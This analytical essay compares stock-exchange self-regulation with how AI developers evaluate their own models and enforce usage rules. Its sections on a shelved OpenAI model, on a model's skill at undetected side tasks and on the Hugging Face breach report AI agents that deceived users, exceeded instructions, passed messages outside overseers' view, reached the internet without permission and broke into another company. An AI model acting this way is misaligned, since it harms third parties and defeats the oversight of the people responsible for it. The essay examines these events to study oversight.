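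ASIC reported in 2016 that signs of insider trading before company announcements had diminished over the previous ten years. This is one of the few measurements of such a reform's outcomes in any country, but ASIC was assessing a market it supervised, and the period began almost five years before it took over supervision. Parliament also increased the penalties for insider trading in 2010, which could explain some of the decline.

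In Hong Kong, the exchange vets companies that want to list, while a public agency, the Securities and Futures Commission, can object to a listing and supervises the exchange's own compliance as a listed company. In 2003 a panel of experts recommended moving the exchange's listing work to the commission. The government accepted the recommendation but dropped it within weeks, after the exchange and others objected.

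Singapore chose an arrangement closer to NYSE Regulation. In 2013 a crash in three small companies' shares wiped out about S$8 billion and led to a large criminal case. In 2017 the Singapore Exchange moved its policing into a subsidiary with its own board, most of whose members were independent of the exchange. In 2025 the authorities announced that this subsidiary would also take over reviewing companies' prospectuses from the central bank, bringing that work closer to the exchange.

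Whether moving regulation from exchanges to a government agency helps depends on the agency. After the Nasdaq and NYSE scandals, Keaveny wrote in *In Defense of Market Self-Regulation* (2005) that government regulation raises some of the same concerns as self-regulation. For example, he cited a complaint by Eliot Spitzer, then New York's attorney general, that the SEC had become too close to the securities industry and was slow to uncover abuses.

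### When the exchange is the offender

Before 1975 the SEC could do little to a negligent exchange except close it or rewrite its rules. Afterwards it usually censured exchanges and made them promise improvements. It began to fine them only in 2012. Treasury & Risk described a fine in May 2014 as the fifth against a US exchange, and Markets Media's *SEC Flexes Reg SCI Muscle* (2018) covered a larger one.

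| Year | Exchange | Penalty | What the SEC's case was about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | NYSE | $5 million | Giving some customers trading data before the public |
| 2013 | Nasdaq | $10 million | Breaking securities law during Facebook's stock market debut |
| 2013 | Chicago Board Options Exchange | $6 million | Interfering with an SEC investigation of a member firm |
| 2013 | Chicago Stock Exchange | $0.3 million | Breaking rules meant to get investors the best price |
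| 2014 | NYSE | $4.5 million | Running services without approved rules or contrary to them |
| 2018 | NYSE | $14 million | Five investigations, covering inadequate backup systems and other failings |

Only the Chicago Board Options Exchange case was about a member firm. The SEC had censured the same exchange in 1989 for failing to enforce its rules and ordered it to address potential conflicts of interest.

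In the other five cases, the exchange had mishandled its own operations. A separate regulatory subsidiary does little about this, because its main job is to police the firms that trade. In the 2014 case, for instance, the NYSE was sending brokers a data feed at 2:00 p.m., although its rules did not allow this before 3:40 p.m. The SEC also said that the exchange had sometimes failed to act after SEC staff told it that it was breaking the rules.

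The fines were small compared with the exchanges' earnings. They seem to increase when an exchange faces similar charges again, since the SEC based the 2018 fine partly on the NYSE's 2014 settlement.

### Who found the failures

The three cases of lax policing differ in who brought them to light:

| Failure | Earlier warning inside | How it came to light | Main reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq dealers' pricing | Committee meeting in 1990, memo in 1992 | Academic study and press reports, 1994 | NASD Regulation, 1996 |
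| NYSE floor brokers | None known | Federal prosecutors told the exchange, 1997 | SEC order to improve surveillance, 1999 |
| NYSE specialists | Internal auditors' reports in 1996 and 1999 | The exchange's own study, 2002 | New governance from 2003, outside audits from 2005 |

The specialist case is a partial exception to the idea that only outsiders find such failures. In June 2002, exchange staff discovered extensive violations by one specialist and began studying the whole trading floor. By December, they had found that the practice was widespread. The exchange could have done this study years earlier, because its software had been producing alerts all along. In both this case and the Nasdaq case, someone inside had described much of the problem in writing, and managers had not acted on it.

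US exchanges separated their policing from their business only after a scandal became public. The UK moved policing out of its exchange before a scandal, and Australia did so mainly to open its market to competition. In both the UK and Australia, a change in the exchange's business gave the government a reason to do this.

Government supervision did not reliably catch these failures early either. The SEC's 1961–63 study had already found Nasdaq's predecessor markets full of dealers who shared customers' information and failed to honor their quoted prices. According to the SEC, its staff considered reassigning exchanges' regulatory work in a review published in January 1994, four months before newspapers reported Christie and Schultz's findings, and thought this unlikely to improve the system.

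The two professors could use Nasdaq dealers' public quotes, so they did not need the NASD's files. AI developers publish no comparable record of the accounts they investigate or the tests they run but do not report, so it would be much harder for an outsider to discover that a developer was overlooking violations.

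## Does the conflict distort developers' own safety evaluations?

Most of the evidence on whether AI developers go easy on their own models comes from documents the developers wrote. These documents are long and often candid, and they show fairly clearly where a developer has discretion. It is much harder to establish whether the developer uses that discretion to favor a release.

### One release, step by step

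In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a new model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, which blocks many requests about biology and computer security. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with fewer blocks, for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair is more than 200 pages long.

The decision starts from thresholds in Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a team would need to develop a new weapon. A model crosses another threshold, for AI research, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up the company's progress, which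 Anthropic takes to mean roughly doubling its pace.

According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an outside summary of the framework, a company official called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination.

| Step | Who does it | Where Anthropic has discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Set the thresholds | Anthropic | It wrote them and can revise them |
| Choose the tests | Anthropic, sometimes with specialist companies | It skipped its older automated tests of AI research, because recent models had beaten the best human scores |
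| Run the tests | Mostly Anthropic's own staff | Which version of the model to test, and how much time and computing power to allow |
| Interpret the results | Anthropic, drawing on outside experts | How to weigh a test score against an expert's opinion |
| Sign off | Responsible Scaling Officer | Whether the evidence as a whole crosses a threshold |

Outside testers contribute, and Anthropic says their findings inform its launch decisions. But no US regulator has to approve any of these steps.

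### Above the benchmark, below the threshold

Anthropic already treats its recent models as having crossed the lower weapons threshold, so the open question was whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed the higher one. Two automated tests, both developed with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, were relevant to that question. In one, the model had to predict and design RNA sequences from a small set of measurements. Anthropic considers the result notable if the model's average beats 75% of the 57 people who have taken the test, and Mythos 5.1's did. In the other, the model had to predict which altered shells of a harmless virus would still assemble, and it beat the specialist software used as the benchmark.

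Anthropic regards such scores as necessary but not sufficient evidence, so the decision depended largely on people's opinions of the model. Anthropic asked experts to develop attack scenarios with the model's help and rate how much the model had added. The biologists gave it a median of 2 out of 4. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. No one gave it a 4, the score for insights that only a world-leading expert could match. Anthropic concluded that the model rarely produced new ideas, judged strategy poorly and made mistakes that only experts would catch, and therefore placed it below the threshold.

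Another reader could have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same results. In one exercise, five biologists worked with AI specialists for 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included experts in plant disease and three did not. The graders could not reliably tell the expert teams from the generalist ones, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely closed the gap in this scenario, but thought the experts kept a modest advantage. It admitted some uncertainty about the threshold and gave the model broader biological safeguards than its weaker models had, which would limit the harm if its judgment was wrong.

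Bias in such judgments might show up as a developer doubting alarming scores more readily than reassuring ones. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored high enough on a test of running influence campaigns to fall in the range of Anthropic's second tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had apparently become too easy and used simulated people as targets. Those are good reasons, but they also suited Anthropic. Anthropic was skeptical of a reassuring result too. On a test of designing DNA that evades gene-synthesis companies' screening, the model met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, far short of the level of concern. Anthropic warned that the scoring was a poor guide to real danger and plans to drop the test. Two results are too few to show a pattern, but making the same comparison across the hundreds of results in published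 system cards would be one of the easier tests for bias.

The evidence for the higher threshold has since grown. For Claude Mythos 5.2, in November, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Anthropic again judged that the threshold had not been crossed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who reviews these cards as they come out, agreed with the decision but asked how high a number would have triggered the threshold. Mowshowitz calls such judgments ultimately "a function of vibes", but grants that they usually lead to good decisions. Unless a developer commits to a number in advance, nobody can show that it moved the threshold.

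### How close is 1.97 to 2?

The threshold for AI research has a number, but the dispute over it has been sharper. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the version in force since July 2026 as requiring two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and AI must plausibly be the cause, rather than, say, more computing power.

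In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report, which it issues periodically to cover the dangers of all its models together. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just under 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

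This comes closer than most evidence to showing distortion, because the company had the same data when it wrote both versions but expressed more confidence in the convenient answer in the public one. The gap is small, however. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but disagreed about the threshold, arguing that the models had plausibly already crossed it.

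METR also made its own estimate, spending 11 weeks examining internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. With a measure this imprecise, an honest evaluator can arrive at a figure above or below 2, and a company can choose the one it prefers without saying anything false.

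Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold also depends on how the wording is read. In its September system card, Anthropic reported no "sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration". METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, so if the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR's central figures therefore fall short if AI by itself must account for the whole doubling, but they meet the test as Cotra reads it, which is that progress has to double and AI has to be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, believes that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

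Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 card, repeats that the company's internal measures show no such acceleration. In early November the company wrote in its S-1, the filing a US company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Investors can sue over material omissions from an S-1, which gives companies a reason to be candid. But the filing came later, when the acceleration may have been greater, so the difference doesn't prove that the earlier statements were slanted.

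Outsiders cannot settle for themselves whether the conflict distorts developers' safety evaluations. The nonprofit METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That commercial reason is plausible, but the redactions leave outsiders largely unable to check the evidence.

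### When the conclusion is right and the evidence is poor

An earlier METR review shows why checking whether a developer's conclusions are correct is not enough. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its evidence included a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and people generally struggle to answer such surveys accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

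METR concluded that the report did not support its claim, and that it would probably have disagreed with the claim on this evidence alone. It accepted the claim anyway because its own tests of the model supported it, as did the absence of any reports of automated research since the release. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report. The miscounted answer favored the company, but a single error could easily be an accident. More generally, a developer that expects to find little danger may accept weak evidence of safety without noticing that it is weak.

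The most systematic comparison of developers' reporting with outsiders' covers other subjects, such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel et al., 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 183 sources of evaluations that appeared after release. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and on bias and environmental impact it had declined over time. Academics and nonprofits covered bias and harmful content more widely and more rigorously. In interviews, developers indicated that they gave such disclosures low priority unless a regulator required them or they helped sell the product.

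The interviews are consistent with a conflict of interest, but they are evidence of neglect more than of slanted results. The study also counted what developers published, and a company may run tests that it never reports. Neglect of environmental harm is weak evidence about tests for weapons, because getting those tests wrong could cause a developer far worse trouble.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders usually can't tell from public documents whether a developer has softened or withheld any negative findings those tests produced.

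### The best of 27

Developers have demonstrably chosen which results to publish in one setting, public rankings of model quality. The website Chatbot Arena ranks models by having users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few large companies privately test many versions of a model and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

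Suppose the 27 versions were equally good, and luck typically moved a score up or down by 10 points (one standard deviation). The highest score would then be about 20 points above the versions' true level on average. Publishing only that score would mislead readers, even though all 27 scores were genuine.

A developer could do the same with safety tests by varying the instructions or the time allowed and reporting the version in which the model seemed least capable. *The Leaderboard Illusion* shows that some companies will use such an opportunity when a better score brings customers and the rules permit it, but it is not evidence that any developer does this with safety tests. Publishing every attempt removes most of the opportunity. Anthropic ran the RNA test eight times for each model and plotted individual runs, though it left out those below the median human score. It has also added new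 measures to that test but still applies its benchmarks to the old ones. Readers would have had good reason to object if it had moved the benchmarks to whichever measure gave the lowest score.

### Days instead of months

Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, says that OpenAI also responded to competition by cutting the time for safety tests before release. In April 2025, staff and outside testers told the Financial Times that they now had days for testing, down from months (Criddle, *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*). One person who had worked on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, said that some of its dangerous capabilities did not emerge until two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

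Automation is a fair answer for tests that a computer can score. It helps less with exercises like those that decided the weapons question for Mythos 5.1, in which experts spent hours working with a model and others graded the results. Developers increasingly depend on such exercises because many automated tests are now too easy for recent models.

Releases have not slowed since. Anthropic published three system cards for major models in about ten weeks in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and two more models later that month, and planned another for October. A developer can test a small update lightly if an earlier model was thoroughly examined, and Anthropic omits some of its more laborious studies for models that don't advance the frontier. But a long series of small updates can add up to a large change that nobody has thoroughly examined.

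### Rewriting the promise

A developer can test its models honestly and still favor release by changing what counts as too dangerous. In early 2026 Anthropic gave up what Thomas calls an industry-leading safety guarantee for new models. The company said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Its revised framework puts less emphasis on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, which the company must publish regularly.

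Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists further changes since the previous report to the thresholds for AI research and new weapons. The weapons threshold had covered models that could "significantly help" people trying to develop a new weapon. It now covers only those that can replace scarce expertise. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, argues that the new threshold is strictly harder to meet, and complains that Anthropic called the change a clarification in a system card, although the framework correctly called it a revision.

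The new wording may have affected the result for Mythos 5.1. In the crop disease exercise, seven of the nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. That looks like significant help, at least with a related problem, but it doesn't show that the model can replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic could reply that the new threshold more accurately describes the obstacle to making such weapons. If so, the change would improve the threshold, even though it is also convenient for the company. Mowshowitz rejects this explanation and doubts that the lack of a brilliant specialist is the only obstacle that matters.

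OpenAI has tied its standards to its competitors' conduct more openly. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully add to the overall danger. Anthropic's August report touches on the same idea by estimating both the total risk from its models and the extra risk given that other companies' models exist. Mowshowitz notes this with approval in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

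A reasonable argument for such clauses is that if a competitor already sells an equally dangerous model, a developer that withholds its own loses business and may prevent little harm. But if every developer has a clause like this, the least careful one can lead all the others to loosen their standards. The New York Stock Exchange dropped its ban on dual-class shares under similar competitive pressure.

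These revisions are better evidence that commercial pressure affects developers' standards than any test result is, because Anthropic itself said that it does. They don't show that developers misreport what their models can do. To find out whether developers do, it would help to know how often they loosen and tighten thresholds, and how soon before a model would have crossed the old threshold they make the change. SB 53 requires notices of changes, which should make the dates easier to collect.

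### Results that cost the developer something

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive. It also went beyond what users had asked for without checking back. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) writes that OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, particularly on tasks done without human help.

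This is strong evidence that internal tests are not only for show. The company's own staff found the faults, and the company gave up a product it had expected to be better than anything it was selling, even though no law required it to.

The incentives were unusually favorable, though. This model's main selling point was that it could work unsupervised, and a model that deceives its users and exceeds their instructions harms the customers who pay for it. OpenAI was also under scrutiny after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, and the interruption was fairly short because it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A harder test would be a model that served its customers well but endangered other people.

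Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview publicly because of what the model could do in cyberattacks. According to the summary of Anthropic's framework, the framework did not require this, and the company made a separate judgment. Companies therefore don't always use their discretion in favor of release. But if a company can be stricter than its own rules when it sees fit, outsiders are less able to predict from those rules what it will do next time.

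Developers also publish findings that embarrass them. In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists, the company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests, and retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic reported that the model gave bad answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and that it was among the best the company had tested at carrying out secret side tasks without detection. In tests of AI agents, Claude Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared.

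These admissions make outright concealment less likely, since a company that wanted only to look good would have left many of them out. But they don't show how Anthropic would treat a finding that threatened an important launch. Anthropic released both models anyway, and none of the revised ratings in the August report rose above "low", so the admissions did the company less harm than canceling a release would have. Some candor is also good for business, because readers tend to trust a company more when it admits faults.

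### Bias, crude measurement or haste

A system card can underrate a danger because of a conflict of interest, crude tests or a lack of time. Each would need a different remedy, so it helps to know the cause.

Crude tests should err in both directions, sometimes making a model look more dangerous than it is. Haste is harder to distinguish from bias, because testers who run out of time find fewer problems and will tend to make a model look safe even if they are honest. Errors that mostly make models look too safe are therefore not enough to show bias.

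A better comparison would have two developers test each other's models as well as their own, with the same tests and the same number of hours. Suppose they reported these numbers of dangerous results per 100 tests (the figures are invented):

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's testers | 20 | 30 |
| Company B's testers | 35 | 25 |

The testers report an average of 22.5 dangerous results for their own company's model and 32.5 for the other company's. Each average includes both teams and both models once, so a stricter team or a more dangerous model can't by itself explain the gap of 10. Repeating the tests would show how much the numbers vary by chance. If they often changed by 15, a gap of 10 would mean little. Doubling the testing hours would show the effect of haste. If all four numbers rose and the gap stayed at 10, both haste and bias would have affected the original results.

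The gap could also come from harshness towards a competitor, a bias that exchanges have shown too. Separating this harshness from leniency towards a company's own models would take a team with no stake in either company, and some models that neither company sells. OpenAI and Anthropic tested the safety of each other's models in 2025, but they did not design the exercise to measure favoritism.

METR's work at Anthropic is a partial test of whether the conflict distorts evaluations, since METR saw much of the company's evidence and had no model of its own to sell. METR and Anthropic both judged the danger low but disagreed about whether a threshold had been crossed. If that pattern held in many cases, it would suggest that the conflict mainly affects borderline judgments. So far there are only a few such reviews, all in areas where even METR's estimates are very uncertain.

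Haste and bias also overlap, because a developer sets its own launch dates. A company that gives its testers five days may get an honest report of what they found in that time, but its commercial interests may still have determined the result. It would help to know how often testers ask for more time and how often they get it.

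## Do developers enforce their rules when it costs them?

Developers test a model before anyone has bought it, but they enforce their usage rules once it has paying customers. Banning a spammer with a free account costs almost nothing. Acting against a popular feature, a large customer or the developer's own research team is much harder, just as stock exchanges found it easier to fine a small trader than to expel a listed company.

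### How an account gets banned

Developers set usage rules that forbid things like running scams or building weapons. Programs called classifiers scan conversations for signs of a breach. To find images of child abuse, developers can also compare a digital fingerprint of each uploaded file with those of known images, a method called hash matching. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes using both automated detection of this kind and reports from users. Staff may then review a flagged account before the developer warns, suspends or bans its owner, who can appeal. In serious cases the developer may also tell the police.

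Money can influence any of these steps. Outsiders would find its influence hardest to notice in the classifiers' settings, because a developer could defend either a sensitive or a cautious setting without mentioning revenue. Suppose 1,000 of a developer's million accounts belong to abusers. A sensitive setting flags 900 of the abusers and 10,000 honest customers, while a cautious one flags 500 abusers and 1,000 honest customers. The cautious setting spares 9,000 honest customers an interruption and saves the developer a lot of staff time, but it misses another 400 abusers.

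US law requires online services to report any child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Anthropic made 15,079 such reports in the first half of 2026, about 84% of them through hash matching. Developers can choose whether to report most other crimes to the police, and Anthropic's summary doesn't include a comparable count of those reports.

### What 11.4 million bans measure

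Anthropic has published the number of accounts it bans since 2024, first in *Platform Security* (2025) and then in *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), which it updated in January and July 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned |
|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Anthropic may have become stricter or better at detection. It may also have gained many more users, or a few spammers may have registered millions of accounts. The totals also combine offenses as different as repeatedly violating the usage policy and signing up from a country Anthropic doesn't serve. Without a breakdown by cause or the total number of accounts, a reader can't tell which explanation is right.

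The appeals data is slightly more informative. Anthropic reversed 1,500 bans after 36,000 appeals (about 4%) in the second half of 2024, and 42,000 after 398,000 appeals (about 11%) in the first half of 2026. Either the company was making more mistaken bans or it had become more willing to admit them.

A count of bans also doesn't show how much revenue each ban cost the developer. Closing 1,000 free accounts opened by one spammer would add 1,000 to the total, while closing the account of a company that broke the rules but pays $10 million a year would add only one.

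OpenAI (2025) reported that since February 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks of accounts that worked together, roughly two a month. Its reports are mostly case studies. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), for example, describes accounts that used invented personas to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States. Google's threat intelligence team also describes hackers who misuse its Gemini models and says that it disables their accounts, but it gives no totals.

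These case studies are useful to other companies' investigators. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that the company began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp. But the offenders are mostly scammers, hackers and propagandists, and no developer would much mind losing them as customers. A ban may also just send them to a competitor, since OpenAI noted in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that some of them use several companies' models.

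Checking a random sample of accounts would measure enforcement better. Suppose a developer with 50 million accounts bans 40,000 for abuse. Reviewers then examine 100,000 of the remaining accounts at random and find 20 abusers. That rate, one in 5,000, implies about 10,000 undetected abusers overall, so the developer caught about 80% of abusers. A serious objection is that reviewers would have to read innocent people's conversations, though a developer could limit the intrusion by removing names and screening accounts with software first.

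### Meta's advertising revenue

In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents that give a rare look at how Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, weighed enforcing its advertising rules against revenue. Meta had estimated that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. In the first half of 2025, according to the documents, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take action that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million.

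Reuters also reported that Meta earned about $7 billion a year from the ads it considered most likely to be scams. At that rate, $135 million was about 4% of what those ads brought in over six months. A team with such a limit could stop many small scammers and still have to let Meta keep earning most of this revenue.

Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. If the software rated 100 advertisers 90% likely to be frauds, all 100 could keep advertising, even though about 90 would be frauds. Meta charged suspicious advertisers below the threshold more, which was supposed to discourage them but also meant that Meta earned more from each suspicious ad it sold.

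Meta replied that the documents gave a selective view of its work. It called the 10% estimate rough and too broad, because it included many legitimate ads, and said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. It also said that users' reports of scam ads had fallen by more than half over 18 months. In an April 2026 alert, the California Department of Justice's *Cybercrime & Technology* (2026) warned residents about investment scams on Meta's platforms and noted that the attorney general had urged Meta to tackle the scams or stop running investment ads.

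Even if the 0.15% figure was only a forecast, someone at Meta had calculated how much enforcement would cost and put it in a planning document. Nobody outside the AI developers knows whether they make similar calculations. Their incentives differ somewhat from Meta's, because a scammer who buys ads pays Meta in proportion to the harm he does, whereas one who uses a chatbot may pay a flat $20 a month. Business customers are more like Meta's advertisers, since they pay for each use of a model.

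### Grok and the paying subscribers

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok often did so and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI's rules already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualization of children.

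At first the company put the responsibility on users. Musk wrote on January 3 that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On January 9, X restricted Grok's image tools on its network to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office objected that this made creating unlawful images a premium service. On January 14, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and Britain's media regulator had opened an investigation, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers.

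X defended the restriction to subscribers as an extra protection that would help it hold abusers accountable. That is partly reasonable, since payment details make people easier to identify. Musk also said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. But X could have turned off the editing of real people's photographs at the start, as it largely did two weeks later. Instead, it first tried the step that might bring in subscriptions.

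The victims mostly had no influence as customers. Many of them used X, but Grok was serving the people who requested the images, and the images drew attention to a product that was competing for users. The pressure on xAI came from governments rather than customers. This is the clearest known case of an AI developer tolerating a breach of its own rules while the feature responsible was popular, although we don't have xAI's internal discussions and can't say how much revenue influenced its decisions.

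### The account OpenAI had already banned

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its software flagged conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees had discussed the account, and some wanted to tell the Canadian police, but the company decided against it.

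OpenAI said that it referred users to the police only when it saw a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and that the conversations had not met this standard. It argued that reporting people too readily could distress them and their families and intrude on their privacy. It contacted the police after the shooting. Under pressure from the Canadian government, it loosened its criteria for reporting and acknowledged that it would have reported the account under the new criteria.

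Reporting the account would have cost OpenAI very little revenue, since it had already given up the customer. The commercial risk was in how other customers would react, because people confide in a chatbot partly on the assumption that its maker won't pass their words to the police. A high threshold for reporting also has a good non-commercial justification. If one in 10,000 people who write about violence goes on to commit it, a developer that reports all of them sends the police 9,999 false alarms for each attacker. But the employees who wanted to report this account had presumably seen something more specific than a user writing about violence.

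The conflict of interest explains this decision less well than it explains the Grok case. OpenAI had detected the breach, had people review it and banned the account, its most severe sanction. It failed at the last step, when it had to weigh a stranger's safety against a user's privacy with no law or outside authority to consult. The ban also accomplished less than it seemed to, because the attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the shooting.

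### Cutting off competitors

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict the use of their models to develop competing ones. A common way to develop a competing model is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a strong model's answers to a huge number of questions. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Google reported the same month that someone had used over 100,000 prompts to try to extract Gemini's reasoning.

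Anthropic argued that distillation is a security problem because the copy can acquire a model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Distillation is also a commercial problem because it lets a competitor cheaply obtain what was expensive to develop. Both problems are present here, and the use of fake accounts would justify a ban whatever the motive for it.

An earlier case had less to do with security. In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models. Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had breached its terms by using its coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard industry practice and noted that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety tests, which limited the harm to the public.

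In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's access to Claude with less than a week's notice. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, a coding software startup. Anthropic cited a shortage of computing capacity, and its co-founder Jared Kaplan also said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf said it had wanted to pay for the full capacity. OpenAI's purchase fell through, another company bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic restored its access. Nobody had accused Windsurf of misuse, so this was a business decision rather than enforcement of Anthropic's rules.

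A company may choose whom it sells to, within the limits of competition law. These cases show how much effort a developer will put into enforcement when it is the victim. Anthropic traced thousands of accounts to particular companies, which takes skilled investigators. Based on the example of the abusive account, we would expect this effort from an operator that bears most of the harm itself. A developer's total number of bans may include many accounts that harmed the developer itself, so it may be a poor measure of how hard the developer works to protect other people.

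### Who knew about the Hugging Face breach

When AI agents break out of a test, the developer has to stop its own research, tell the victims and admit what happened, because there is no customer to ban. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, after using a shared software service to exchange messages and reach the internet. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) and its accompanying technical report give the dates.

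| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert leads responders to the message board. On-call staff let the test continue |
| July 5 | Responders find that agents have taken control of the software service. They repair it, and testing resumes two days later |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
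| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing who was responsible |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
| July 19–20 | Another alert leads OpenAI to evidence against its own agents, and it informs Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI had three warnings before the attack. According to the company, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although another team had seen it in use in May. As at the New York Stock Exchange, the people who could have acted on the warnings failed to do so. Hugging Face, meanwhile, had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted.

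California alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. OpenAI gives a somewhat more favorable account, in which its staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files on July 20 and contacted the company. Hugging Face confirmed the match and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Once OpenAI had made the connection, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day.

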